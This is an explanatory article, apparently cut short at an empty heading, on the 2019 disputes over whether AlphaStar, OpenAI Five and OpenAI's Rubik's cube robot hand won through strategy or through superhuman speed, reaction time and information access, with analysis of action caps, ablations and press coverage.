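# Disputes over the AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Rubik's cube robot hand demonstrations

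## The three demonstrations and what was claimed for them

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and Dactyl are three AI systems that became widely known in 2019. AlphaStar, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI Five, built by the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions at the team game Dota 2. Dactyl, also from OpenAI, is a five-fingered robot hand that turned a scrambled Rubik's cube until every face showed a single colour. All three systems learned mostly through trial and error on a very large scale, and both laboratories presented the results as progress towards AI with much broader abilities.

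Critics mostly accepted that the events had happened but disagreed about what they were evidence of. They questioned whether AlphaStar had won through better strategy or just better clicking, how much of Dota 2 OpenAI Five had played, and whether a robot "solves" a cube if another program works out the moves.

### How the systems learned

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to choose actions that increase a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives a description of the game, or of the robot's fingers and the cube, and picks an action. From time to time it also receives a reward. In all three systems the agent is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values (about 159 million in OpenAI Five). Training changes these values gradually so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

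The obvious reward in a game is one point for a win and minus one for a loss. This is hard to learn from because a StarCraft II agent takes thousands of actions before the game ends, and the result doesn't show which of them mattered. To make learning easier, OpenAI added smaller rewards during the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward that also counts such things as characters' deaths and the resources a team collects. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict what human players did in a large set of recorded games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found that this training put the agent above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

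An agent that learns a competitive game also needs opponents. In self-play, the opponent is a current or past copy of the agent. OpenAI Five played its newest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest. Older versions help because an agent that plays only its latest self can forget how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (30 October 2019) illustrates this with a rock-paper-scissors agent that favours rock, switches to paper to beat rock, then to scissors, and then back to rock. DeepMind's remedy was league training, a form of self-play in which some agents, called "exploiters", train only to find weaknesses in others. Exploiters need not be good all-round players, because their job is to keep presenting the main agent with whatever it handles badly.

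Unlike the two game-playing systems, the robot hand had no opponent. OpenAI trained its network in a simulator, where dropping the cube does no harm, and relied on domain randomization, which means training in many varied simulations so that the network also works on a real robot. OpenAI varied the simulated cube's size and mass, the friction of the fingers, and many other properties.

Researchers track an agent's progress with ratings, which they estimate from wins and losses and use to predict who will beat whom. These include StarCraft II's matchmaking rating (MMR), the Elo system used in chess, and TrueSkill, which OpenAI used. Under Elo, a player rated A can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) points per game against a player rated B, so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. On OpenAI's TrueSkill scale, an agent that acts at random is rated zero, and a lead of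 about 8.3 corresponds to winning 80% of games. A single number per player cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and StarCraft strategies form many such circles. An agent can have a very high rating and still lose every time to one odd tactic if few of its rated opponents have tried it.

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure what it contributed. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, for example, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the network that reads the cube's position from camera images, then trained it again without randomizing the simulated images. The second network did better on simulated images, misjudging the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees, compared with 6.5 for the first. On real images, its error was about 129 degrees, compared with 8 for the first. Ablations are often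 the closest thing to direct evidence of why a system succeeded, so DeepMind's own ablations on action limits and the camera bear on the AlphaStar dispute.

### The two games and the cube

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time war game, so players act simultaneously rather than taking turns. In its main competitive form, two players face each other, and each chooses one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, write that a player must accumulate two resources (minerals and gas), construct production buildings, amass an army and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings to win. Spending resources on workers early allows a bigger army later but leaves the player weaker in the meantime, so much of the strategy concerns when to invest and when to fight.

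StarCraft players divide skill into micro, the control of individual units in combat, and macro, the management of economy, production and overall plan. *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) links micro to quick reactions and accurate control, and macro to the player's higher-level strategy. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, ran a small survey about AlphaStar's play and discarded the answers on macro after finding at least three somewhat different uses of the term. A laboratory's claim that its agent has superior macro is therefore a little ambiguous.

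Two things limit what a human player can see. Fog of war hides any part of the map that is not near the player's own units and buildings, so players send scouts to learn what the enemy is building. The camera then limits the player to about one screen of the visible area at a time, plus a coarse overview map. The version of AlphaStar that won in December 2018 played with fog of war but without the camera limit.

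Valve's Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. The teams hold opposite corners of a square map, and the game ends when one team destroys a structure called the ancient in the other's base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy throughout the game, and players earn gold from them to buy items that make their heroes stronger. Fog of war applies here too, though teammates share what they see. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Players first pick their heroes from a pool, which had 117 heroes in the full game and 17 in OpenAI Five's version. Berner and colleagues treat reaction time as the main measure of dexterity in Dota because each player steers one hero and not an army, whereas StarCraft players count actions per minute. OpenAI Five was five copies of one network, each controlling one hero.

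A Rubik's cube has six rotating faces, and a player solves it by returning each face to one colour. Akkaya and colleagues broke the hand's task into flips, which bring a different face to the top, and quarter-turns of the top face. The Kociemba solver, a classical algorithm that uses no learning, supplied the list of movements, and the trained network had to carry them out with the fingers of one hand without dropping the cube.

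### What happened and what the laboratories said

AlphaStar first played a professional, Dario Wünsch (TLO), on 12 December 2018. TLO specialises in Zerg but used Protoss for the match, and lost 5–0. A week later Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the strongest Protoss players in the world, also lost 5–0. DeepMind kept both results private until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, MaNa played one more game, against a new version of the agent that had to move a camera as people do, and won.

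DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, stated that the private matches took place "without any game restrictions". It also made the claim that caused most of the dispute, suggesting that AlphaStar's success was due to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" and not to faster clicking, faster reactions or its raw interface, which gave the agent a list of all visible units and their attributes without a screen. In support, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than either professional, that it took about a third of a second to react, and that in internal tests the camera version was almost as strong as the one with the raw interface. "Suggest" was DeepMind's own verb, and it is a fair one because averages over a whole game reveal little about the few seconds that decide a battle.

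DeepMind presented a second version of AlphaStar in October 2019. It viewed the game through a camera, had tighter limits on its actions, and played all three races. It competed anonymously on the public game server, where it rated above 99.8% of ranked players. By then, DeepMind described the January agent as "preliminary". Some criticisms of the January agent do not apply to the October one.

OpenAI Five lost to professionals in 2018 at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. OpenAI continued training it, for a total of about ten months and 45,000 years' worth of games, and on 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) announced it as "the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game". Berner and colleagues concluded more generally that self-play reinforcement learning can achieve "superhuman performance on a difficult task". But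 they wrote that a single showmatch indicates a very high level of skill and does not prove that the agent understands the range of challenges human players can invent. OpenAI opened the agent to the public for four days partly to find out whether it did.

The robot hand followed on 15 October 2019. OpenAI's post *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) had the same title as the research paper, in which Akkaya and colleagues claimed success at "a manipulation problem of unprecedented complexity". In the post, OpenAI went further, saying it believed that training a hand to do such tasks "lays the foundation for general-purpose robots". It also disclosed that the hand failed more often than it succeeded on the hardest scrambles, and that Kociemba's algorithm picked the solution steps.

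### From "it won" to "it is generally capable"

These results alone do not show that the systems, or AI in general, had acquired something like broad competence. That conclusion needs at least five further premises. No laboratory set them out as premises, but they came up repeatedly in the disputes.

1. **The contest measured decisions, not speed or access to information.** StarCraft II rewards fast hands as well as good plans, so a player with a mediocre plan and inhuman control of its units might beat a better strategist. The same goes for a player who sees everything at once. If either happened, the win shows little about judgement.

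2. **The task was the whole task.** The agent must have faced the game that people play, with its full range of options. In January, AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, a choice that DeepMind disclosed in the same post that spoke of no restrictions. OpenAI Five's short list of heroes raises the same problem.

3. **The learned part did the hard work, and did it reliably.** All kinds of systems combine trained networks with ordinary hand-written code, and a success counts in favour of learning only to the extent that the network did the part that impresses people. It also has to happen often enough that a good video is typical. The cube hand is the obvious test case, though hand-written rules also decided what OpenAI Five's heroes bought.

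4. **The skill holds against new opponents and tactics.** TLO and MaNa each met AlphaStar with almost no chance to study it. Human players improve by working out what an opponent does badly and then doing it again, and an agent whose training has ended cannot adjust in reply.

5. **Skill at this task indicates competence at others.** There are two ways to read this. On one reading the agent itself could do other things, which is plainly false of AlphaStar: it plays StarCraft II and nothing else. On the other, the training method could produce good agents for other tasks, which might well be true and is a claim about engineering as much as about the agent.

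If one premise is false, this argument for general competence fails, though its conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Korzekwa writes that either AI can plan over long periods, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or some tasks that seemed to require all of these abilities did not, at least not at a high level. The score is consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing them requires looking at how the agent won.

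The laboratories asserted some of these premises and not others. DeepMind came close to asserting the first outright. OpenAI treated the fourth as an open research question, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues noted that AlphaStar's anonymous online games did not directly measure how it would fare against opponents who played it repeatedly. On the fifth, both laboratories generally made claims about their methods. DeepMind hoped that AlphaStar's techniques would help with problems such as weather prediction and language understanding, and Berner and colleagues hypothesised that theirs could solve any continuous contest between two teams that a laboratory can simulate on a large enough scale. These ambitious claims concern what researchers might build next, though readers can easily mistake the phrase "general-purpose learning" for a claim that the existing systems are general-purpose learners.

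Press coverage often went further than the labs did. *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019), a post on the blog Super Punch, reposted a news passage that attributed the agent's edge to "smarter and more efficient decisions" and left out DeepMind's hedging. In *Have Hope, Humanity*, published in *Fortune*, Newcomb (2019) joked about "robot overlords" on a quest to take over. The MIT Technology Review headline *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* suggested that the hand had learned the puzzle, although the article itself described the achievement as one of dexterity.

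People also disputed how far OpenAI was to blame for such headlines. In *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov pointed out that the laboratory tends to brief journalists before most other researchers see the work, so articles appear on the day of the announcement. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the post misleading and, as The Next Web reported, held OpenAI responsible for the exaggerated stories. His complaint has some force against the title, since most people who hear that a machine solved a Rubik's cube will picture it working out the moves, but less against the text, where OpenAI named the algorithm that worked them out.

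## Whether AlphaStar and OpenAI Five won by speed

In January 2019, DeepMind denied that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa by clicking faster. Its main evidence was a chart of how many commands each player gave per minute, in which AlphaStar had the lowest average of the three. Many StarCraft players who watched the games were sure that no human could control an army like that. The chart doesn't contradict them, because it covered whole games, including quiet stretches, and they were talking about the fights.

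### What APM, EPM and reaction time measure

Actions per minute (APM) is the number of commands a player issues in a minute, including redundant ones. How actions are counted depends on the software. According to *Actions per Minute*, a page on the competitive gaming wiki Liquipedia, one replay-analysis program for the original StarCraft counted selecting a unit but not clicking on the overview map, and kept a separate tally for unit control. In StarCraft II, most orders with a target, such as an attack on a particular enemy, count as two actions, an order without a target counts as one, and moving the camera doesn't count.

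Effective actions per minute (EPM) is actions per minute (APM) with redundant commands removed, such as selecting a unit that is already selected. Professionals issue many such commands, which players call spam, so their EPM is much lower than their APM. Early in the second game against AlphaStar, MaNa switched rapidly between selecting the workers and selecting the main building, without giving an order to either. Korzekwa, who went through the replays, guessed that this might warm up the fingers, and then tried spamming against StarCraft's built-in opponent. Korzekwa averaged 130 APM with spam and 50 without, and played about equally well both times.

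EPM counts commands, so it is still a poor guide to effort. A Zerg player who holds down one key to turn many larvae into soldiers can issue dozens of commands in under a second, all of which have an effect.

Reaction time is the delay between an event in the game and the first action that responds to it. In January, DeepMind gave AlphaStar's average as 350 milliseconds. David Silver, who led the project with Oriol Vinyals, explained that the agent looked at the game about every 250 ms, and that sending the observation, computing an action and sending it back took about 100 ms more. The agent chose how long to wait before each look. It could therefore respond in about 100 ms to an attack that began just before a look, but might take a third of a second or longer to respond to one that began just after. Viewers pointed out that DeepMind's chart included delays below 100 ms.

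The October version worked in the same way. Vinyals and colleagues reported that processing took about 110 ms after each look and that the agent waited 370 ms on average between looks, though a wait could last several seconds. Professionals take longer than 110 ms to respond to almost anything, but they respond much faster than an agent that has just chosen not to look for two seconds. The average therefore doesn't show that the agent could be either faster or slower than a professional.

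### Why the averages mislead

DeepMind reported mean actions per minute (APM) of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days after the announcement, it clarified that TLO's figure was so high because TLO used rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command while the player holds the key, and a key binding that moved units in and out of control groups (sets of units that a player can select with one key). It also acknowledged that AlphaStar's effective APM bursts were sometimes higher than both players'.

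One of the two human figures was mostly an artefact of a keyboard setting, so only the comparison with MaNa was of much use. That comparison is also weak, because it averages speed over a game of about ten minutes, while a fight may last ten seconds. AlphaStar's average of 277 APM amounts to 2,770 actions in a ten-minute game. Suppose it fought one decisive ten-second battle at 600 APM, which takes 100 actions. Fighting at half that speed would have taken 50 actions and lowered its average for the game only to 272.

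DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's low average action rate partly to its early training on human replays. Silver explained that with each action the agent also chose how many steps to wait before the next one, and that it first learned these pauses from people. It therefore clicked at a roughly human rate in the long stretches when speed matters little, which lowered its average without requiring any restraint in battle.

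Korzekwa's breakdown of the second MaNa game shows that even peak figures can mislead. MaNa was faster than AlphaStar both on average (270 APM to 180) and over each player's fastest five seconds (615 APM to 495). But MaNa's peak came from the flicking between workers and building described above. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, as it moved units through a dangerous approach, concentrated fire on the weakest enemies and lifted others off the ground with a special ability.

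### The January cap

AlphaStar did have a speed limit in these games, though DeepMind left it out of the announcement. Vinyals gave the details a day after the broadcast, in answer to questions from players. The system dropped any action that would take the agent above these limits:

| Window | Limit (actions per minute) | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
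| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The third column, which is calculated from the second, matters most. A limit on a five-second average doesn't restrict how the agent spreads its 50 actions within the five seconds. The agent could take all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 per minute, and then do nothing for four. The average would still be 600, and the system would not drop any actions. The longer windows restrict such bursts only a little. A second burst of 50, five seconds after the first, would use up the 15-second allowance, and the agent would have to wait until the fifteenth second to act again, but many fights are over by then.

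In practice the agent couldn't go quite that fast. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 ms and AlphaStar takes at most one action per step, which limited it to about 22 actions per second. That is still more than 1,300 per minute, over twice the nominal limit.

Confusion about units made the argument worse. DeepMind's cap applied to the agent's actions, but spectators were reading the game's APM counter, which could count a single agent action more than once. They saw the counter pass 1,000 during battles and concluded that the cap either didn't exist or didn't work. Vinyals replied that the game's multipliers explained the discrepancy. His reply answers the charge that AlphaStar broke its limit, but not the more interesting charge that the limit was much too generous.

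Vinyals said that DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard and had based its APM limits on human statistics. Humans do reach 600 APM for five seconds at a time, but they do it by spamming and holding down keys, which produces useless commands. An agent with a cap set from human APM can use those same actions for useful commands.

### The case that speed decided the games

Critics kept returning to AlphaStar's use of Stalkers against MaNa. A Stalker is a Protoss unit that shoots from a distance and can learn to "blink", or teleport a short way. A skilled player can blink a damaged Stalker out of range just before it dies, so it survives and keeps shooting. Professionals do this with modest groups, but AlphaStar did it with a large army split into three, closing in on MaNa from several directions at once. MaNa lost despite having built Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers easily.

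When someone asked MaNa the next day whether decisions or mechanics had won the games, MaNa chose mechanics, saying that AlphaStar had come out ahead whenever the two armies were of similar size and that few moments had depended on a crucial decision. This is probably the best single piece of testimony on the question because MaNa had just played the agent, though a professional who has lost 5–0 might prefer to blame superhuman mechanics. The 20 people who gave usable answers to Korzekwa's informal survey mostly agreed with MaNa, rating peak APM and AlphaStar's view of the map as the two most important factors in the result.

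The complaint was about precision as well as speed. AlphaStar didn't use a mouse. It specified which units it wanted and where they should go, so it never misclicked, and it could pick ten wounded Stalkers out of a crowd as easily as it could select the whole army. A person has to drag a box or click each one. DeepMind conceded in its post that the agent's actions "may be more precise". A cap on the number of actions doesn't remove this advantage, because precision makes each permitted action more effective.

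MaNa also criticised AlphaStar's tendency to stick to basic units, but this may have been a sound choice given how well it could control them. If an agent can control Stalkers so well that they beat the units meant to counter them, building more Stalkers is a good plan, even though it would lose for a human. Reinforcement learning will find that plan. This makes it hard to divide the credit between AlphaStar's strategy and its speed, since its speed determined which strategies were worth learning.

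Aleksi Pietikäinen argued in an essay that AlphaStar's speed compensated for a weakness in how it had learned. According to *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong post, the essay put AlphaStar at more than 1,000 actions per minute over five-second periods and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. Young, in *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*, repeats the essay's comparison with Serral, whom Pietikäinen considered by far the fastest player in the world. Pietikäinen held that the two might average similar effective actions per minute, but that AlphaStar could reach double Serral's rate during a battle.

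Pietikäinen argues that AlphaStar learned to spam needless actions by imitating human replays, which are full of them. Under a strict cap it would have wasted much of its allowance and played badly, so DeepMind had to set a loose one. The loose cap then let AlphaStar reach superhuman speed whenever it did not waste its actions. If he is right, the high limit was there to make up for a defect in imitation learning, and it contributed a good deal to the wins.

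The essay's claim about DeepMind's reasons is conjecture, and Vinyals explains the same numbers differently, by citing human statistics. A commenter on the LessWrong post also pointed out that a high cap is unfair only if the agent turns its spam into useful actions. If the agent never stopped spamming, which is how the commenter read the essay, it wasted much of its allowance and the high cap gave it less of an advantage than it appears to.

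The agents seem to have spammed at some times and not at others. Vinyals said that they often spammed, for instance by repeating move orders, and that their effective actions per minute (EPM) were much lower than their total actions per minute (APM). Korzekwa looked at the fights and found no spam. An agent that spams only outside fights has a low average EPM but an enormous advantage in battle. If so, Pietikäinen's charge of superhuman speed stands, whatever DeepMind's reasons were for the cap.

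### How fast humans are in a fight

In early 2019 there was little evidence beyond players' impressions of how fast humans act in combat, so Korzekwa measured it to compare them with AlphaStar. Korzekwa asked players on a StarCraft forum to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays that included at least one of them. Korzekwa kept 15 after discarding files that were too old to open and those that repeated a player, map or pairing of races, then used a replay program to get each player's actions per minute in five-second blocks. For each player, Korzekwa took the three highest peaks in the game, watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting at the time, and added two to four more blocks in which the player clearly was. Korzekwa analysed the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa in a similar way.

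The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat. In combat their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, with a few much higher. Korzekwa rechecked the high peaks and found that they tended to include spam or bursts of production orders given during the fight. He was not confident that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat orders alone. One winning player never exceeded 215 in the fights Korzekwa recorded.

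AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute over five seconds of combat in 14 cases, and more than 500 in six, without spamming actions or switching between control groups. In the MaNa game where it needed the least speed, it still peaked at just under 500.

The study has weaknesses, most of which Korzekwa lists. Someone who was not an expert at the game judged whether a player was "mainly fighting". The software placed events a few seconds off, which is a large error when the blocks are five seconds long. The sample is also small. Correcting some of the errors, however, would strengthen the conclusion. Korzekwa looked for fast players, so the human figures are probably on the high side. Five-second blocks also average out the sub-second bursts that the January cap permitted.

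Korzekwa's figures for AlphaStar are about half of Pietikäinen's, probably because the two used different counters, though they may also have looked at different battles. The absolute numbers matter less here than that Korzekwa measured the humans and the agent with the same tool.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, and that this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics supposed. That seems about right for the games against MaNa. The study shows that AlphaStar fought faster than professionals do, but no replay can show directly whether it would have lost at their speed. There is much less evidence for DeepMind's statement that the wins were due to better decisions "rather than superior click-rate". The evidence about clicking that DeepMind gave with the statement was the averages and a chart of each player's APM distribution, neither of which separated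 fights from the rest of the game or useful commands from wasted ones.

### The October cap

An early-2019 article in Game Developer predicted that AlphaStar could overcome the objection about APM limits with more training. DeepMind later trained a new version under stricter limits, which it had worked out with TLO. These limits applied to the anonymous online games and allowed the agent at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds.

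DeepMind explained in a footnote that one agent action combines a selection, an ability and a target, and can count as up to three actions on the game's APM counter. The new limit of 22 agent actions in five seconds, or 264 per minute, therefore allowed up to 792 APM. January's limit of 600 per minute was also in agent actions, so it would have allowed up to 1,800 APM on the same conversion. The five-second allowance fell from 50 agent actions to 22, a cut of 56%. Camera movements now also counted towards the limit, although the game's counter ignores them.

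Vinyals and colleagues published the resulting EPM for the agent and for human players in online games. The middle two columns show the EPM that the agent and the players each exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, 99.9th percentile | Humans, 99.9th percentile | AlphaStar, maximum | Humans, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 | 571 | 873 |
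| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average rate of effective actions is slightly above the human one for every race, and its peaks are well below. In January, by contrast, the agent had a low average and very high bursts. For raw APM, which includes redundant commands, Vinyals and colleagues give averages of 200, 205 and 259 for AlphaStar and 260, 234 and 317 for the humans. Dividing the effective rates by the raw ones gives a rough estimate that 81% to 92% of AlphaStar's actions were effective, depending on the race, against 65% to 71% of the humans'. By October, at least, the agent had mostly stopped spamming, if it ever spammed as much as Pietikäinen supposed.

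The lower peaks are weaker evidence than they seem. No human gives 4,166 separate orders a minute, about 70 a second, so the highest human figures must come from held keys. The table also combines combat with the rest of the game. Korzekwa's study suggests that human peaks mostly happen outside combat, whereas AlphaStar's peaks had been a problem in combat. An agent whose peaks all came in combat could stay below every human figure in the table and still fight faster than any of the human players. Ruling this out would require the same table for combat only.

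AlphaStar's maximum raw APM as Zerg was 1,192, well above the 792 that the cap seems to imply. The cap applied only to non-duplicate actions, so repeated production orders may not have counted toward it. If so, the excess came from building units rather than fighting, but Vinyals and colleagues don't say whether this happened.

Other evidence points towards a real change. Before DeepMind published its figures, Korzekwa looked casually through some online replays from players who believed they had met AlphaStar, though they were guessing. The highest peaks were about 380 APM, and even those did not come in combat. In a statement accompanying the research paper, TLO wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, and that the agent felt "very different" from the January version. TLO was by then a DeepMind consultant and a co-author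 of the paper, so this is not an independent verdict, but TLO had played against the January agent, which few others with an opinion on it had done.

### What happens when the cap changes

DeepMind also tested the effect of the limit by training separate agents under caps ranging from zero actions to unlimited. It rated each agent by its results in 11,000 full games against a fixed set of test agents. The middle column gives each cap in agent actions.

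| Cap, as a share of the October limit | Actions per 5 seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | – | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on the agent's actions lowered its rating by four points, a negligible change. Cutting the limit to a tenth of its original value, or about 26 actions a minute, lowered the rating by almost 400 points. Even then the agent rated far above StarCraft's strongest ordinary built-in opponent, which scored 603 on the same scale and which DeepMind put at about the level of a middling human player. At 26 actions a minute the agent is slower than nearly any human, so speed does not explain its strength at that limit.

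At the other end, more speed made the agents worse. The standard agent was rated 148 points above the unlimited one, so it should win about 59% of their games by the formula that Vinyals and colleagues print, or about 70% by the usual Elo formula, which uses powers of 10 instead of *e*. Vinyals and colleagues had not expected more speed to make the agents worse. They suggest that an agent with a loose cap may spend its training refining its micro instead of learning a wider range of strategies.

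Extra speed didn't help in the ablation, but that doesn't rule out speed as the reason AlphaStar won the January games. All the test opponents were other AlphaStar agents, with the same perfect precision and no hands to slow them down. Superhuman control of Stalkers might help little against an opponent that also has it, but a great deal against MaNa. No human played any of the seven agents, so we don't know how their ratings would translate into results against people.

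The setup was also narrow. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map, the training run was much shorter than the full one, and the league had no exploiters. With longer training, the agents with loose caps might have finished refining their micro and then learned the rest of the game.

If anything, the ablation fits the critics' account of January rather well. The January limit of 50 actions per five seconds is about 227% of the October limit, which puts it between the last two rows of the table. DeepMind suggested that agents in that range put too much into micro and too little into varied strategy. MaNa similarly described an opponent with wonderful unit control that built almost nothing but basic units.

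DeepMind separately tested the agent trained only to imitate humans by having it play against itself under different action limits. The October cap did not affect its results. This is unsurprising for an agent that copies human players and so seldom needs more actions than a human takes, but it suggests that the cap is at least not crippling.

### OpenAI Five's reflexes

The same dispute over Dota 2 was smaller and concerned reaction time, since rapid clicking brings little benefit to a player who controls one hero. In mid-2018 OpenAI Five responded to events in about 80 ms, faster than a human can. OpenAI raised the delay to 200 ms before that summer's matches against strong human teams, and said it had seen no evidence that this changed how the agent played. It attributed the agent's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes. In the final system, which beat OG, the delay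 varied between 167 and 267 ms.

OpenAI's remark is an informal observation, not an ablation, so it deserves less weight than DeepMind's table. The sequence of results is a better argument. OpenAI Five lost to professionals at The International in August 2018 with a reaction delay of 200 ms, and it beat the world champions eight months later with a delay in the same range. Faster reflexes therefore can't explain the improvement. OpenAI had changed other things in between, including the amount of training.

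OpenAI Five's fast reactions could have been necessary for its win. Its delay of around 200 ms is close to what people achieve in a simple test of pressing a button when a light comes on. In a team fight, a human has to notice which of ten heroes has done something, decide whether it matters and choose a reply, which takes longer. OpenAI Five had the same short delay for every event it could observe, however many happened at once. Players often try to interrupt an enemy's spell in the fraction of a second it takes to cast, and an opponent that never misses such a chance is harder to beat than its average delay suggests. To find out how much this mattered, OpenAI would have had to train or test the agent at, say, 400 ms and play the professionals again.

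### StarCraft at one-tenth speed

Saying that AlphaStar won by speed suggests that removing its speed advantage would show who is the better player. Suppose that MaNa replayed the December games with the clock at one-tenth of its normal rate, while AlphaStar kept its January limits for each second of game time. A professional who gives 300 orders a minute would then give 50 per second of game time. That equals the theoretical burst under the January cap, and MaNa could sustain it for the whole battle. MaNa could rescue every Stalker, attend to three fronts in turn and click on exactly the right unit. MaNa would probably win at least some of the games.

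But the slow clock would also have given MaNa ten times as long to think. A former semi-professional player, replying to Korzekwa on LessWrong, argued that the whole APM debate rested on a misunderstanding of skill at StarCraft, which the player saw as the ability to work out the right actions very quickly. A weak player needs seconds to find the next move and a professional finds it almost at once, so on this view an agent that computes even faster is simply better at the game and has won fairly.

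The argument that quick computation is a skill has some merit, since nobody calls a chess grandmaster's quick judgement an unfair advantage in a game with a clock. But it does not explain all of AlphaStar's advantage, because some of what looked inhuman was execution. MaNa knew to pull back a damaged Stalker, but could not do it for dozens of them at once. And even if quick computation counts as skill, a win that depends on it is rather weak evidence of long-term planning, which people hoped StarCraft would measure.

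Slowing the game down also makes it a different game. David Choi, a DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaStar's interface, illustrates this with chess in a 2020 master's thesis. With no time limit, chess becomes a matter of brute-force search, and with a limit of one microsecond it becomes a contest in writing efficient programs. StarCraft's designers balanced the units for ordinary human dexterity and attention. At one-tenth speed, Stalkers might beat Immortals no matter who was playing, and MaNa's years of experience would come from a different game.

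A better test is to keep the game at normal speed and slow the agent to human speed. The agent wins by speed to the extent that its plans then stop working. The Stalker plan that beat MaNa's Immortals would very likely fail, because it is already known to fail when humans try it. The October agent reached a very high rating against people under a much tighter action cap, so its plans mostly passed, though some doubt remains about its precision and how fast it fought. DeepMind did not report a rematch between MaNa and the December agents under the October cap, which would have been the most direct way to settle the argument.

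## What the agents could see, and what a fair match would require

AlphaStar's December agents would still have had an advantage over MaNa in a rematch under the October cap, because they received everything their units could see all at once. MaNa saw only a small part of the map at a time and had to move the view by hand.

### What AlphaStar received in place of a screen

The January agents used StarCraft II's raw interface, which lets a program exchange data with the game directly. Each time an agent looked, it got a list of every unit and building it could see, its own and the enemy's. The October agent got a similar list with some details withheld. According to Vinyals and colleagues, that list covered up to 512 units and included each one's type, owner, position, health, and the time until it could attack again. The October agent also got coarse maps of the terrain and a summary of its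 own resources.

The network processed the whole list together and output, in sequence, a type of action (such as moving or building), the units to carry it out, a target (a unit from the list or a point on the map given by its coordinates), and the time to wait before its next observation. The agent had no picture of the battlefield and no cursor, so it could command units in opposite corners of the map as easily as units side by side.

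David Silver, quoted in Synced (2019), explained that AlphaStar saw any enemy unit that fog of war or invisibility did not hide, which meant anything a human could have seen by moving the camera there. The rules therefore gave MaNa access to the same information, but AlphaStar had all of it immediately and without spending any actions.

A human player needs time and commands to get the same information, because checking on a second battle means moving the camera away from the first. DeepMind called this an "economy of attention". Vinyals roughly estimated, when he answered players' questions after the broadcast, that a game took about 1,000 moves without camera movements and two to three times as many with them, partly because people move the camera more than they need to. He said DeepMind had relaxed the limits on the agent's view mostly to save computing.

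Seeing more and acting faster also reinforce each other. AlphaStar's Stalkers closed in on MaNa from several directions at once. Speed alone wouldn't let a human do that, because a human can't see three fights on one screen.

### DeepMind's defence of the raw interface

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had an implicit focus of attention even without a camera. According to its analysis, the agents "switched context" about 30 times per minute, about as often as MaNa and TLO did.

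This count shows where the agent was acting, not what it could see. In January the agent looked at the game about every 250 ms, so it saw the whole visible map about 240 times a minute, while a person who switches between parts of the map 30 times a minute gets 30 partial views. AlphaStar could leave a quiet base alone for a minute and still react when an enemy arrived there, whereas MaNa might not notice. AlphaStar may also have switched at a similar rate to human players because it imitated human replays, in which players work on one place and then move to another.

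DeepMind's second piece of evidence was better because it came from changing the interface. DeepMind trained two new agents against the existing league, one with the raw interface and one that had to control a camera and could act only within the camera's view. The camera agent was almost as strong as the other, exceeding 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. DeepMind took this as a sign that the raw interface hadn't decided the matches.

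But this rating came from an internal leaderboard, not from games against people. A good way to beat a player with a camera is to attack in two places at once, because the player has to neglect one of them. The league agents had learned against opponents without cameras, so they probably had little reason to develop such tactics. In the live game, MaNa then beat a camera prototype that had trained for seven days. The October agents trained for 44 days, and their best rating against people was 6,275. This suggests that the internal figure was too high, although the tighter action cap may explain part of the difference.

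### The October camera

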